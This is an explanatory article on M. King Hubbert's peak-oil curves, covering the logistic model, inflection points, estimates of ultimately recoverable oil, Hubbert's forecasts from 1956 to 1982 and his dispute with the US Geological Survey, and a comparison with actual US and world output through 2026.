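# Hubbert's Peak-Oil Curves and the Problem of Calling Saturation Too Early

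## How an oil production record is turned into a forecast of its peak

Peak oil is the moment when oil production, in one region or in the whole world, reaches its highest rate and begins a lasting decline. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the best-known method of forecasting it to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) predicted that US crude oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. The peak came in 1970, and the bell-shaped Hubbert curve became the standard picture of how a finite resource is depleted. But most of the dates that Hubbert's followers later gave for a world peak passed without a lasting decline, and after 2008 the fracturing of low-permeability rock lifted US output above its 1970 level.

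### Production, reserves and the ultimately recoverable resource

An oil record can be plotted as a production rate or as a running total. The production rate, P, is the amount of oil extracted per year, and cumulative production, Q, is all the oil extracted up to a given date. P is the slope of the graph of Q, and Q is the area under the graph of P. P can rise and fall, but Q never falls. When production grows rapidly, recent output makes up most of Q. The United States had produced about 53 billion barrels (Gb) by the end of 1955, and by Hubbert's count the first half took 80 years and the second half only 16.

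A forecast also requires an estimate of the ultimately recoverable resource, or URR, which is all the oil that a region will ever yield. *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, divides the URR into oil already produced, reserves in known fields, oil in undiscovered fields, and future reserve growth, meaning later upward revisions to what known fields will yield. Reserves are only the oil that companies expect to extract from known deposits under stated technical and market conditions. Engineers grade proved reserves as having a 90% chance of profitable extraction, and wider categories add oil with a 50% or 10% chance.

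Proved reserves are therefore much smaller than what remains of the URR. At the start of 1956, US proved reserves stood at 30 Gb, less than a third of the 97.5 Gb that Hubbert thought the country had yet to produce. This makes it misleading to estimate when oil will "run out" by dividing reserves by yearly output, as is commonly done. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* computed that ratio for the world from 1980 to 2016 and found that it rose by about half a year each year, even though output grew by more than 50%. Companies were adding to reserves faster than they drew them down.

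The URR is the better quantity for a long forecast, but nobody can measure it in advance. When Sorrell and Speirs wrote, estimates for the world's conventional oil, which flows from ordinary reservoirs, ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 Gb, compared with 1,128 Gb produced by 2007. Some economists reject the concept. Morris Adelman, whom Sorrell and Speirs quote, called the oil left in the ground "an amount unknown, probably unknowable and ultimately unimportant", since cost and price determine how much of it anyone extracts. The dispute is over whether the URR stays roughly constant as prices and techniques change. If it does not, a forecaster who treats it as constant will get the date of the peak wrong.

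### What follows from a finite stock

Hubbert started from the fact that fossil fuels took some 500 million years to accumulate. The amount that forms within a few thousand years is negligible, so industry is using up a fixed initial supply. Production from such a supply cannot grow exponentially for long. US oil output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would have brought it to about 100 billion barrels a year, nearly twice what the country had produced in all the years up to 1956.

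The production rate starts at zero, before the first well, and returns to zero when extraction ends. The area under the curve cannot exceed the amount of oil originally in the ground. The rate must therefore have at least one maximum, but these conditions determine little else about the curve, since infinitely many curves satisfy them. In *The Present World Energy Situation*, Hubbert (1958) wrote that they set limits within which future production must lie.

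Some real production curves in that family have several peaks. In Ohio, production passed through three maxima between 1890 and 1900 and then declined slowly. Illinois had two peaks, decades apart. Glacial drift covers most of the state, so the prospectors who started developing its oil around 1905 had only scattered rock outcrops to guide them. They found most of what that method could find in about five years, and output then declined for a quarter of a century. A new round of exploration with the seismograph began in 1937, and a considerably higher peak followed in 1940. A forecaster who had fitted a single bell curve to the Illinois record in 1930 would have concluded that the state had little oil left to produce. Modellers now often describe such a history with a multi-cycle model, which adds together several bell curves, one for each wave of discovery or technique. Hubbert himself wrote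 in a 1982 paper, quoted by Sorrell and Speirs, that there was "no necessity" for a single maximum or for symmetry.

To predict when production will peak, a forecaster needs both an estimate of the total recoverable amount and an assumption about the shape of the production curve. For example, Hubbert estimated the world's recoverable coal at about 2,500 billion tonnes and yearly output at about 2 billion tonnes. At constant output, the coal would last 1,250 years. If output rose to three times that level, the peak would come around 2150, and a higher maximum would bring it sooner.

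### The logistic curve

The usual assumption is the logistic curve, which Pierre Verhulst introduced in 1838 and which became a standard model of population growth. It starts from exponential growth, in which yearly production is a fixed fraction k of everything produced so far:

P = kQ

Growth of this kind never stops. The logistic model multiplies it by the share of the recoverable oil that is still in the ground, where U is the ceiling of the cumulative curve, that is, the URR:

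P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

While Q is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As Q approaches U the bracket shrinks towards zero, and production shrinks with it. Solving the equation for the cumulative total gives

Q = U/(1 + exp(−k(t − tm)))

where t is the year and tm the year in which Q reaches half of U. Plotted against time, Q is a symmetric S-curve. Its slope, P, is a bell, and this bell is the Hubbert curve in the strict sense.

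In the second equation, annual production, kQ(1 − Q/U), is a parabola when plotted against Q. It equals zero at Q = 0 and at Q = U, so it peaks midway, at Q = U/2, when half of the recoverable oil is gone. Substituting U/2 for Q gives a peak production of k × U/2 × 1/2, or kU/4, per year. The decline afterwards mirrors the rise.

Researchers disagree about whether there is any reason for oil production to follow this formula. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* finds the model inaccurate but offers an economic reading of its two factors: Q represents the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and users, which drives growth, and the bracket represents the increasing difficulty of extraction. *Hubbert’s model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), by the physicist Alfred Cavallo, argues that no physical or chemical law makes cumulative production logistic, and that prices, politics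 and market rules shape output as much as geology does. Jean Laherrère, a leading user of such curves, defends them on statistical grounds in *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000). The output of a single field is usually lopsided, but the sum of a great many fields tends towards a symmetrical bell. His argument requires a large population of fields, a single geological domain, and exploration undisturbed by politics or economic shocks, and few countries meet all three conditions.

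The rule that production peaks when half the recoverable oil has been used comes from the formula, not from depletion itself. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025) models depletion with different equations that also produce a bell-shaped curve, but in that model world output peaks in 2042, when only about 37.5% of the recoverable oil has been used.

### Two turning points that are easy to confuse

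An inflection point is where a curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. The cumulative curve has one at the production peak, where Q is 50% of U. The yearly curve has one much earlier, while production is still rising. At that point, the yearly increase reaches its maximum and begins to shrink.

To locate the inflection point, where production rises fastest, let x be the fraction of U already produced. The yearly increase in P is proportional to x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), which is largest on the rising side when 1 − 6x + 6x² = 0, at x = 0.211. Production at that point is exactly two-thirds of its eventual peak. Laherrère's *Oil & Gas Journal* article gives the same result as rules of thumb: the peak rate is 1.5 times the rate at the inflection, U is about 4.7 times the oil produced by then, and the peak follows 1.317/k years later.

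An invented region with U = 100 Gb and k = 0.08 per year makes the gap visible.

| Years from the peak | Cumulative production (Gb) | Production rate (Gb per year) | Yearly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 3.9 | 0.30 | +0.022 |
| −30 | 8.3 | 0.61 | +0.041 |
| −16.5 | 21.1 | 1.33 | +0.062 |
| −10 | 31.0 | 1.71 | +0.052 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| +16.5 | 78.9 | 1.33 | −0.062 |

When the yearly production curve starts to flatten, output will keep growing for another 16.5 years and rise by half before it peaks. Almost four-fifths of the oil is still in the ground at that point.

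The two points are easy to confuse because writers use the same term for both. When Hubbert noted in 1956 that US oil production had passed an inflection point in about 1952, he meant the yearly curve, which was still 18 years from its peak. Growth had shown an even earlier sign of slowing in about 1930, when US output began to fall below the straight line that steady percentage growth makes on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who took that break as a sign that the peak was near would have been four decades early. The percentage growth rate turned down in about 1930, the yearly increase in about 1952, and output itself in about 1970.

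The earlier inflection is also hard to find in real data, because depressions, wars and production quotas put bumps in the record. Laherrère tried several candidate years for the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. With the inflection in 1950, his Hubbert curve gave a URR of 150 Gb and a peak in 1967; with 1956, it gave 230 Gb and 1975. For the same production rate at the inflection, a Gaussian (normal) curve has a peak about 10% higher than a Hubbert curve, because it inflects at a lower fraction of its peak height. Laherrère holds that no forecast is possible before the yearly curve has inflected, unless there are separate data on discoveries or reserves.

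### Assuming the ceiling or fitting it

Forecasters have obtained U in two ways. One is to take it from geologists and draw a production curve with that total area under it. Hubbert did this in 1956 by counting squares on graph paper. For Illinois, each square stood for 0.5 Gb and the state's geologists put the ultimate total at about 4 Gb, so the curve had to enclose about eight squares. Past production had filled three and a half. The remaining four and a half were too many for the tail of the existing decline, so Hubbert concluded that a third wave of discovery and production was still to come. The procedure requires no logistic formula. Hubbert published no equation for the 1956 curves, although *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* treats them as logistic. Laherrère points out that the US curve has a fatter top than a logistic curve, and he thinks Hubbert probably drew it by hand.

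If the forecast assumes a ceiling, any error in the geologists' estimate of that ceiling carries over into the forecast. The error moves the peak date less than one might expect, because rising output uses up the extra oil quickly. Sorrell and Speirs report that in a simple logistic model of world production, each additional billion barrels of ultimately recoverable resources (URR) delays the peak by only 4.7 days. An additional 1,000 billion barrels would delay it by about 13 years.

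The other way is to estimate the ceiling from the production record. The forecaster treats U, k and tm as unknowns and finds the values that best fit the logistic to the data. A popular shortcut, Hubbert linearisation, divides the logistic equation by Q, which gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U). If the model holds, a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line, and extending the line to P/Q = 0 gives U. According to Cavallo's *Oil & Gas Journal* article, Hubbert turned to fitting in 1962, choosing by eye the curve that best matched US cumulative production.

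Fitting works best when the data cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic to US crude oil from traditional extraction methods. The data already covered 85% of the curve, and the estimated uncertainty on the ceiling was 2.8% either way. That margin holds only if the logistic is the right formula and no other kinds of oil are added to the category. It does not apply to tight oil, which lies in low-permeability rock and needs horizontal drilling and fracturing. Even with so much of the curve covered, the fitted midpoint fell in June 1976, almost six years after US output had peaked.

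*A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fitted the logistic to world production up to 2016 and obtained a ceiling of 1,922.5 Gb, with a curve that ran close to the data throughout. By then the world had produced 1,423 Gb and had another 1,707 Gb of reported proved reserves, a total of over 3,100 Gb. Reported reserves are open to doubt, especially those of the OPEC exporters, but the fitted ceiling could be right only if they were more than three times too large. Linearisation of the same data gave an even lower ceiling, 1,740 Gb. A close fit to past production is evidently weak evidence of how much oil will be produced in all, and it is weaker early on, when curves with very different ceilings can match the same record.

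These distinctions apply to any growing quantity that someone believes is levelling off. Yearly additions that are still rising, but by less than before, have not yet peaked, and a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve is not independent evidence that a ceiling is near. Mistaking slower growth in additions for a peak, or treating the fitted ceiling as such evidence, can easily lead to a premature saturation call. This is a claim, refuted by later growth, that growth has reached its turning point or is about to.

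## Hubbert's own forecasts and the methods behind them, 1956 to 1982

Hubbert changed his method several times between 1956 and 1982, but his forecasts for the United States changed little. He put the ceiling on cumulative production between 150 and 200 Gb and the peak in the 1960s or about 1970. His critics objected to the logistic formula and, above all, to the ceiling.

### The curves of 1956

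Hubbert built the lower US ceiling, 150 Gb, from published estimates. L. G. Weeks, a geologist at the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, had put the recoverable oil under US land at 110 Gb, assuming the production practices of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 Gb because the production record of the previous two decades suggested that Weeks's estimate was somewhat low. He then added 20 Gb for the offshore areas. As a check, he scaled the geologist Wallace Pratt's estimate of 170 Gb for all US liquid hydrocarbons by the share of crude oil in proved reserves, which gave 144 Gb. *M. King Hubbert and His Contemporaries* describes some of these early ceilings as mere consensus figures. Hubbert later recalled that most of the industry people he asked expected between 150 and 200 Gb.

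Hubbert's ceiling for world oil production was less certain. Weeks had estimated about 1,000 Gb, including 155 Gb for the Middle East, but by 1956 proved crude oil reserves there had already reached some 200 Gb. Hubbert raised the estimate for the Middle East, the world's most important oil region, to 375 Gb, more than double Weeks's figure from a few years earlier. He called the new figure a rough order of magnitude and arrived at a world total of 1,250 Gb.

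Hubbert drew the US curve by counting the squares under it, as he did for Illinois. Each square stood for 25 Gb, so a ceiling of 150 Gb allowed six squares under the curve, and past production had filled slightly more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to come later and be higher than the current rate. But old reservoirs produce oil ever more slowly, so the long decline would need much of the remaining area. Hubbert concluded that one could hardly draw the curve any other way, and that it had to peak in about 1965. Raising the ceiling to 200 Gb added as much oil as eight fields the size of East Texas but moved the peak only to about 1970.

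For the world forecast, Hubbert also had to assume a height for the peak, as he did for coal, because the world had used so little of its oil that the area under the curve did not determine when the peak would come. He assumed a maximum of about two and a half times the production rate at the time, which put the peak in about 2000.

Hubbert estimated the ceiling for US natural gas from the ratio of gas to oil. Wells in 1955 produced about 4,200 cubic feet of gas for each barrel of oil, while proved reserves held 7,500. He multiplied each ratio by the 97.5 Gb of oil still to be produced and added past gas production, which gave ceilings of 540 and 860 trillion cubic feet. He trusted the reserves ratio more because the reserves were a larger sample, and he adopted Pratt's figure of 850 trillion. For Texas, he simply allotted 40% of the national totals.

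| Forecast of 1956 | Assumed ceiling | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| US crude oil, lower ceiling | 150 Gb | about 1965 |
| US crude oil, higher ceiling | 200 Gb | about 1970 |
| Texas crude oil | 60 Gb | about 1965 |
| World crude oil | 1,250 Gb | about 2000 |
| US natural gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | about 1970 |
| Texas natural gas | 340 trillion cubic feet | about 1970 |

Hubbert anticipated the objection that better techniques would increase the amount of recoverable oil. Producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground, and he expected that share to grow. But secondary recovery, which forces more oil out of a depleted reservoir by injecting water or by other means, works slowly. He thought improvements made in the next 10 or 15 years were unlikely to change the date of the peak much and would more probably make the decline gentler. This argument is reasonable for old reservoirs,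 but it does not cover techniques that open up rock from which nobody had been producing, as later happened with tight oil.

Judging the forecast depends partly on whether Hubbert meant 200 Gb as an upper limit. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023), a hostile history, treats it as the most he thought possible. In the 1956 text, however, Hubbert only supposed that his first estimate might be 50 Gb too low, to show how little the date would change. He did not say that the total could be no higher, although he compared the extra 50 Gb to eight East Texas fields, which suggests that he thought the margin generous.

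The shape of the curves confirms that Hubbert did not draw them with the logistic formula. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, a letter by the forecaster Richard Duncan, points out that the US oil curve is not symmetric about its 1970 peak. The world oil and US gas curves are also asymmetric about their peaks. Hubbert said years later that he had shaped the US oil curves by hand to enclose the right area and end in a gradual decline.

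### The same inputs in a logistic curve

It is still useful to see what a logistic curve would have given him. The calculation below is a reconstruction; Hubbert fitted no logistic in 1956. It uses two of his numbers: the United States had produced 52.5 Gb by January 1956, and it produced 2.42 Gb in 1955. With the latter taken as the rate at the start of 1956, the growth constant for any assumed ceiling U is

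k = P / (Q(1 − Q/U))

and the number of years until the peak is

ln(U/Q − 1) / k

For U = 150 Gb, k is 2.42 / (52.5 × 0.65), or 0.071 per year. The logarithm of 97.5/52.5 is 0.619, and dividing it by k gives 8.7 years, which puts the peak late in 1964.

| Assumed ceiling (Gb) | Share already produced | k (per year) | Peak year | Peak rate (Gb per year) | Peak in Hubbert's drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
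| 150 | 35% | 0.071 | 1965 | 2.7 | about 1965 |
| 200 | 26% | 0.063 | 1972 | 3.1 | about 1970 |
| 300 | 18% | 0.056 | 1984 | 4.2 | not drawn |

The logistic agrees well with the hand-drawn curves. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives the height of Hubbert's higher curve as 3 Gb a year, and the logistic gives 3.1. The two methods differ more at larger ceilings. Hubbert later wrote that doubling the lower ceiling to 300 Gb would have delayed the peak only to about 1978, six years earlier than in the logistic. This is probably because a hand-drawn curve can leave more than half of the oil for the decline, which makes the peak earlier.

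All three logistic curves have the same cumulative production and the same yearly output at the start of 1956. They are also close for earlier years. Ten years before, cumulative production would have been 31.4 Gb on the lowest curve and 32.5 Gb on the highest. In 1955 output would have been growing by 2.1%, 3.0% or 3.6% a year, depending on the curve, and a mild recession or a change in production quotas could easily hide that difference. The production record therefore gave little basis for choosing among the three peak dates. The choice depended instead on the assumed ceiling, which came from geologists' judgement.

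Hubbert thought the strength of his method was that errors in the estimate of total recoverable oil changed the predicted peak date so little. Within the range he used, a third more oil delayed the peak by five years. The date shifted more across the range of estimates that others soon proposed.

### A world inflection in 1951 or 1952

In the 1956 paper, Hubbert also thought that the curve of yearly world oil output had passed its inflection point in 1951 or 1952, and that the largest yearly increases were therefore already in the past.

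His own figures made this unlikely, at least for a logistic curve. A logistic production curve inflects when 21% of the ceiling has been used, and Hubbert estimated that the world had used about 7% of its initial oil and gas. If the inflection point had come at 7% of 1,250 Gb, or about 88 Gb, the ceiling would have been only about 415 Gb, a third of the figure he was using. World output had grown by 7% a year during its exponential phase. A logistic with a ceiling of 1,250 Gb, 7% of it used and output still growing at that rate, would have inflected in the early 1970s. Hubbert drew his curves freehand, so he was not bound by these proportions, and the paper does not formally contradict itself. But with so much oil left, three or four years of slightly slower growth were weak evidence of an inflection.

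Later production refuted the claim, though the available totals are not quite comparable and allow only a rough check. *1952 Petroleum Productive Capacity* (1952) put the oil available outside the Soviet bloc in January 1951 at 12.0 million barrels a day, or 4.4 Gb a year. That figure overstates output because it measures capacity, and understates the world total because it omits the Soviet bloc. In 1977, according to Deming, the world produced 21.7 Gb. Even with a fifth added to the 1951 figure for the missing countries, output roughly quadrupled in 26 years. The average yearly increase was then about 0.63 Gb, compared with about 0.37 Gb for 7% growth on the adjusted 1951 base, so the curve kept steepening long after Hubbert thought he saw it bend.

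This was a premature saturation call, though a limited one. Hubbert did not date any peak from an inflection point. He placed the inflection of world coal production at about the start of the First World War, yet expected coal to peak around 2150. The inflection in US oil production, which he put at about 1952, was also hard to see. In his own later account, US output rose in a straight line, which has no inflection point, from 1932 until 1970, apart from a sag after 1957.

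### Discoveries as an early signal

By 1959 Hubbert was looking for evidence that did not depend on an assumed ceiling. In *Techniques of Prediction with Applications to Petroleum Industry* (Hubbert, 1959), he observed that US oil production had trailed discovery by a nearly constant 10 to 11 years since 1925. Companies must find and develop oil before they can produce it, so the discovery curve can be used to forecast the production curve.

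The method needs only two published series. Cumulative discoveries, D, are the oil already produced plus the proved reserves, R:

D = Q + R

The yearly rate of discovery therefore equals production plus the yearly change in reserves. Reserves grow while companies find more oil than they extract. When reserves peak, the yearly change is zero, so discovery equals production. After that, companies extract more than they find, and reserves shrink. If the discovery curve has the same shape as the production curve and runs about 10 years ahead of it, reserves should peak about halfway between the peaks of discovery and production.

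In 1959 Hubbert put the peak of discovery at about 1952–53 and reported that proved reserves had reached their maximum late in 1957. From this he inferred that production would peak 10 to 11 years after discovery, in about 1962–64. In 1962 he moved all three dates later, putting the peak of discovery at 1957, the maximum of reserves at 1962, and the peak of production in the late 1960s. The apparent peaks in discovery and reserves behind his 1959 forecast had been false. One reason may be that "discoveries" here include upward revisions to old fields, which enter the record in the year companies report them, so a few good years of revisions can carry the curve past an apparent peak.

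The revised dates come from a report on energy resources that Hubbert wrote for the National Academy of Sciences after President Kennedy asked the Academy for advice on natural resources. Published estimates of the US ceiling by then ranged from 150 to 590 Gb. Hubbert ignored them and estimated the ceiling from the data. He tried several formulas on the record of cumulative discoveries from 1901 to 1962, and the logistic was the first to fit well.

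To find the ceiling he rearranged the logistic equation so that it would plot as a straight line against time:

ln(U/D − 1) = ln N₀ − k(t − t₀)

Here N₀ is the value of U/D − 1 in the starting year t₀. One has to guess the ceiling U before making the plot, which then shows whether the guess was good. The line flattens in later years if U is too high and drops steeply if it is too low. Hubbert searched for the value that kept the line straight and got U = 170 Gb and k = 0.0687 per year. On that curve, discovery had peaked at the start of 1957. Production followed 10.5 years behind, so it would peak in mid-1967 at 2.92 Gb a year.

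This forecast was a real improvement on the one from 1959. Output in the 48 contiguous states peaked in 1970, about three years later and 11% higher than predicted. The signals also worked before the peak was clear from production data. As late as 1971, annual output showed no clear sign of a downturn, although reserves and discoveries had been falling for years.

The 170 Gb ceiling had much weaker support than the quality of the fit suggested. In the Oil & Gas Journal, Alfred Cavallo refitted the logistic curve to the US production data from the 1962 report. The best fit had a ceiling of 150 Gb and a peak in 1964, but the goodness of fit gave no reason to prefer that ceiling to others, including one twice as high as Hubbert's. Cavallo also pointed out that US wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day in 1962 while another 3.6 million barrels a day of capacity stood idle, because state regulators,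 above all in Texas, were limiting production to market demand. Hubbert had noted this idle capacity but had not built it into his curve. Output could have risen by half without any new wells, so the flattening of the production curve after 1957 was partly due to regulation.

### Ryan's objection

J. M. Ryan criticized Hubbert's choice of formula in a 1965 discussion of the Academy report, on the limitations of logistic projections, in the bulletin of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Hubbert replied there in 1966. John Ryan, a retired Exxon executive who is probably the same man, later wrote an article for the International Association for Energy Economics. He objects that the logistic forces the decline to mirror the rise, and he recalls that demographers had tried the curve on human populations and failed. He adds that predictions of exhaustion are nearly as old as the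 industry, and that the US Geological Survey was warning around 1910 that the country was running out of crude oil.

Hubbert gave his fullest answer on symmetry at a symposium in 1980. *Global oil depletion* (Boyle and Bentley, 2008), a sympathetic review of peak forecasts, reports that he again denied that the curve had to be symmetric. He held that any symmetry in his curves came from the data, and that the test was whether the logarithmic plot stayed straight.

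That test was somewhat persuasive by 1980, after ten years of falling output, but much less so in 1962, when the production data covered only the rising side and the discovery data reached at most five years past the supposed peak. A straight plot up to that point shows that the rise resembled the first half of a logistic, but a curve with a slower decline and a much larger total could have risen in nearly the same way. Hubbert's reply also doesn't address the experience of the demographers, whose curves had also fitted until population growth departed from them. The US Geological Survey repeated the general complaint in a 1975 circular, remarking that users of logistic and similar projections had often ignored the inherent limitations of these methods.

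### Oil found per foot of drilling

In 1967 Hubbert introduced a method based on the oil found per foot of exploratory drilling instead of calendar time. Prices and regulation can speed up or slow down drilling, and so distort any curve plotted by year. He expected the oil found per foot to depend mainly on geology and technique, and hardly at all on the economy.

Hubbert first had to correct for the fact that estimates of a field's size start small and grow for decades after drillers first report it. He tracked how the estimates for fields of a given age had grown and used the average pattern to scale up recent finds. On the data he had by 1972, the first estimate was only about a tenth of what a field would finally yield. He then credited the whole scaled-up amount to the year the field was discovered.

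He divided US exploratory drilling into blocks of 100 million feet. The first four blocks had found between 200 and 300 barrels per foot on average. The fifteenth, which ended in 1966, found 35. Through this decline he drew an exponential curve,

R = R₀ exp(−βh)

in which R now stands for the oil found per foot and h for the total footage drilled. The area under the whole curve is R₀/β, and this is the ceiling. With R₀ at 186 barrels per foot and β at 0.111 per 100 million feet, it came to 168 Gb, of which drillers had already found 136 Gb.

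The agreement with his 1962 estimate of 170 Gb impressed Hubbert. It is better evidence than a second logistic fit would have been, because the method uses drilling records and a different formula. But both calculations depend on estimates of proved reserves, and both extrapolate future discoveries from the industry's past experience. If drillers later turned to a new kind of deposit, both methods would fail.

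Hubbert repeated the exercise for a Senate committee in a review published in 1974. The logistic again gave 170 Gb, and the drilling method gave 172 Gb. The review presented the curves with little explanation, and Jean Laherrère, in the Oil & Gas Journal, calls Hubbert "somewhat reticent" about the mathematics behind them. Hubbert published the full derivation only in 1982, twenty years after first using the formula in a forecast.

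That derivation starts from production as a function of the oil already produced, which one can write as a power series:

P = c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + …

Production is zero when Q is zero, so c₀ must be zero. It is zero again when Q reaches the ceiling, and the simplest series that can return to zero there stops at the Q² term. Production is then a parabola in Q, which means that Q follows a logistic curve over time. Hubbert stated explicitly that the real curve need not be a parabola. His derivation gives the logistic as the simplest curve with the right endpoints. It does not identify a mechanism in the oil industry that would produce a logistic, although Hubbert insisted in the same paper that good prediction requires understanding the mechanism.

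By 1982 Hubbert had three new estimates of the ceiling on cumulative production, from a logistic fit, a drilling curve and the straight-line plot now known as Hubbert linearisation. They ranged from 162 to 165 Gb, and he gave a final figure of 163 Gb, plus or minus about 2. That margin measures how closely his methods agreed. He allowed separately for surprises in geology and technique, and accepted that an estimate up to 20% higher, or about 196 Gb, might be possible. His estimate covered only conventional oil in the 48 contiguous states and their continental shelves, which excluded Alaska and oil shale. Many later comparisons use total US production, which includes oil he had excluded.

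His other ceilings changed more. He raised his ceiling for US gas from 850 trillion cubic feet in 1956 to about 1,000 in 1962 and 1,050 in 1972, then lowered it to 870 in 1980. For the world he continued to assume ceilings. Boyle and Bentley list 1,350 and 2,100 Gb in 1969, and 2,000 Gb in 1977. His later world forecasts put the peak at about 1995, with output of about 40 Gb a year, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, a 2014 conference abstract. The assumed ceiling rose by 60% after 1956, but the expected peak moved about five years earlier because world output had grown much faster than he had projected and would use up even the larger stock sooner.

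### The dispute with the Geological Survey

At a United Nations conference in 1949, Hubbert conceded that past estimates of petroleum reserves had "usually been wrong on the low side—and often grossly so" (quoted in Deming). According to Deming, Richard Gonzalez replied in 1957 that Hubbert's own ceiling of 150 to 200 Gb would prove too conservative. Gonzalez wrote that the Department of the Interior considered 300 Gb reasonable, and that even this might look low in another 20 years.

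The largest estimate, 590 Gb, came from the US Geological Survey. Vincent McKelvey, then its Assistant Chief Geologist, gave it to Hubbert's Academy committee as the official figure. Hubbert mentioned it in the report but rejected it because he could not reconcile it with the industry's record of discoveries. The Survey kept to figures of about that size for several years. In the logistic reconstruction above, a ceiling of 590 Gb moves the US peak to about 2002, so the dispute over the ceiling affected whether the country could expect to have five years to prepare or forty.

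Hubbert extrapolated from what drillers had found, while the Survey's geologists estimated how much oil-bearing rock the country had and inferred how much oil it should hold. *Energy Resources of the United States*, by Theobald, Schweinfurth and Duncan, describes the Survey's 1972 estimates as generally resting on "geologic projections of favorable rocks". Zapp had asked in *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States* (1962) how meaningful the industry's statistics were as a guide to future supply.

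Hubbert's best argument against the geological method was that sediments vary widely in how much oil they hold. By his figures, the Los Angeles basin held about 95 times as much recoverable oil per unit of sediment as the 48 states did on average. Geologists cannot tell where in that range a region falls before anyone has drilled it, so an estimate from rock volume alone may be wrong by a factor of 100. Sterman and Richardson (1983) give him some support in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*. They simulated world oil with a known true total and applied both methods to the simulated data. Hubbert's method could find the total as early as 20 years before the peak, while estimates from geological analogy were too high throughout. This result depends on their model's assumptions and may not hold for an industry that changes what it counts as oil.

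Hubbert thought of the ceiling as a physical quantity that drilling gradually reveals. McKelvey's best argument was that it depended on technique as well as on rock, so no record of past drilling could settle it. In 1959, as Deming recounts, he wrote that ingenuity could increase usable resources "to an unpredictable extent". This position is hard to refute, and it weakens the case for Hubbert's narrow margins, but it gives no reason to choose the Survey's 590 Gb over 300 or 1,000.

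Each side also explained the other's figures by its motives. Hubbert believed that estimates had jumped after 1956, with hardly any new information, because the industry disliked what the old ones implied. Deming attributes Hubbert's pessimism to his involvement in technocracy, a 1930s movement that wanted technical experts to run the economy. These charges may help explain why the quarrel became so bitter, but they don't help determine how much oil there was.

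Politics settled the matter for a time. McKelvey became director of the Survey in 1971, but US production had peaked the year before, and the 1973 oil embargo made scarcity look real. President Carter's administration accepted Hubbert's outlook and forced McKelvey out in 1977. According to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, officials then used Hubbert's forecasts to justify refusing subsidies for domestic exploration.

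By the end of 2021 the United States had produced 239 Gb of oil, by Deming's count, which includes Alaska and tight oil. That is more than either of Hubbert's 1956 ceilings and well below the 300 Gb that Gonzalez, one of his opponents, defended. But a logistic curve drawn in 1956 with a 300 Gb ceiling would have put the peak in 1984, 14 years after the one in 1970. Hubbert's closest forecast of the date used a ceiling that proved too low for the country as a whole.

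## Peak forecasts compared with what was later produced

A peak forecast implies a date and height for the peak, a rate of decline and a total output, and it can be right about some of these and wrong about others. Its measured accuracy also depends on which kinds of oil the comparison includes.

### US and world production up to 2026

US crude output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 and had fallen to 1.8 billion by 2008. Deming gives 4.0 billion for 2018, the first year above the old record, and 4.5 billion for 2019. In 2025, the latest full year, output averaged 13.7 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). That is 5.0 billion barrels for the year, 43% above the 1970 peak.

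US crude output again averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in the first half of 2026, 2% more than a year earlier. Much of the increase came from the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, which supplied 48% of US crude in 2025, according to *US Crude Oil Production Hits Record 13.6M bpd* (2026). The EIA attributes the Permian's growth to higher prices. US crude sold for an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026. Producers in the Permian's two largest basins reported that they needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs.

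World output was about 5 billion barrels a year when Hubbert made his first forecast. In 1966 it passed 12.5 billion, the maximum he had assumed for 2000. By 2016 it had reached 35.2 billion, according to the BP figures in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*. Those figures include the light liquids produced with natural gas, and series that leave out some of these liquids give lower totals.

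The 2026 figures need separate treatment because of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) gives estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly oil-importing countries. World supply was 105.4 million barrels a day in October 2026, or 38.5 Gb a year. This was 2.9 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, which implies supply of about 108.3 million in October 2025. From March to September 2026, supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier.

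Depletion did not cause the 2026 drop in oil supply. Supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October as Gulf exports resumed, and exhausted fields do not recover in two months. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reports that the IEA expected supply to exceed demand in the fourth quarter despite continued attacks on shipping. The 2026 figures are therefore no evidence that a peak forecast has come true, and 2025 is the latest year that is much use for judging one.

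### The forecasts and their outcomes

Predictions of an early peak predate Hubbert's curves. David White, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, wrote in 1919 that US production would soon pass its peak, possibly within three years. In 1921 Victor Anderson, president of the Colorado School of Mines, expected the average middle-aged man to live to see the world's oil wells virtually exhausted.

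President Jimmy Carter made the most prominent forecast of the 1970s in a televised address in April 1977, when he said that world oil production could probably keep rising for "another 6 or 8 years". He did not cite a production curve or give a maximum level of output.

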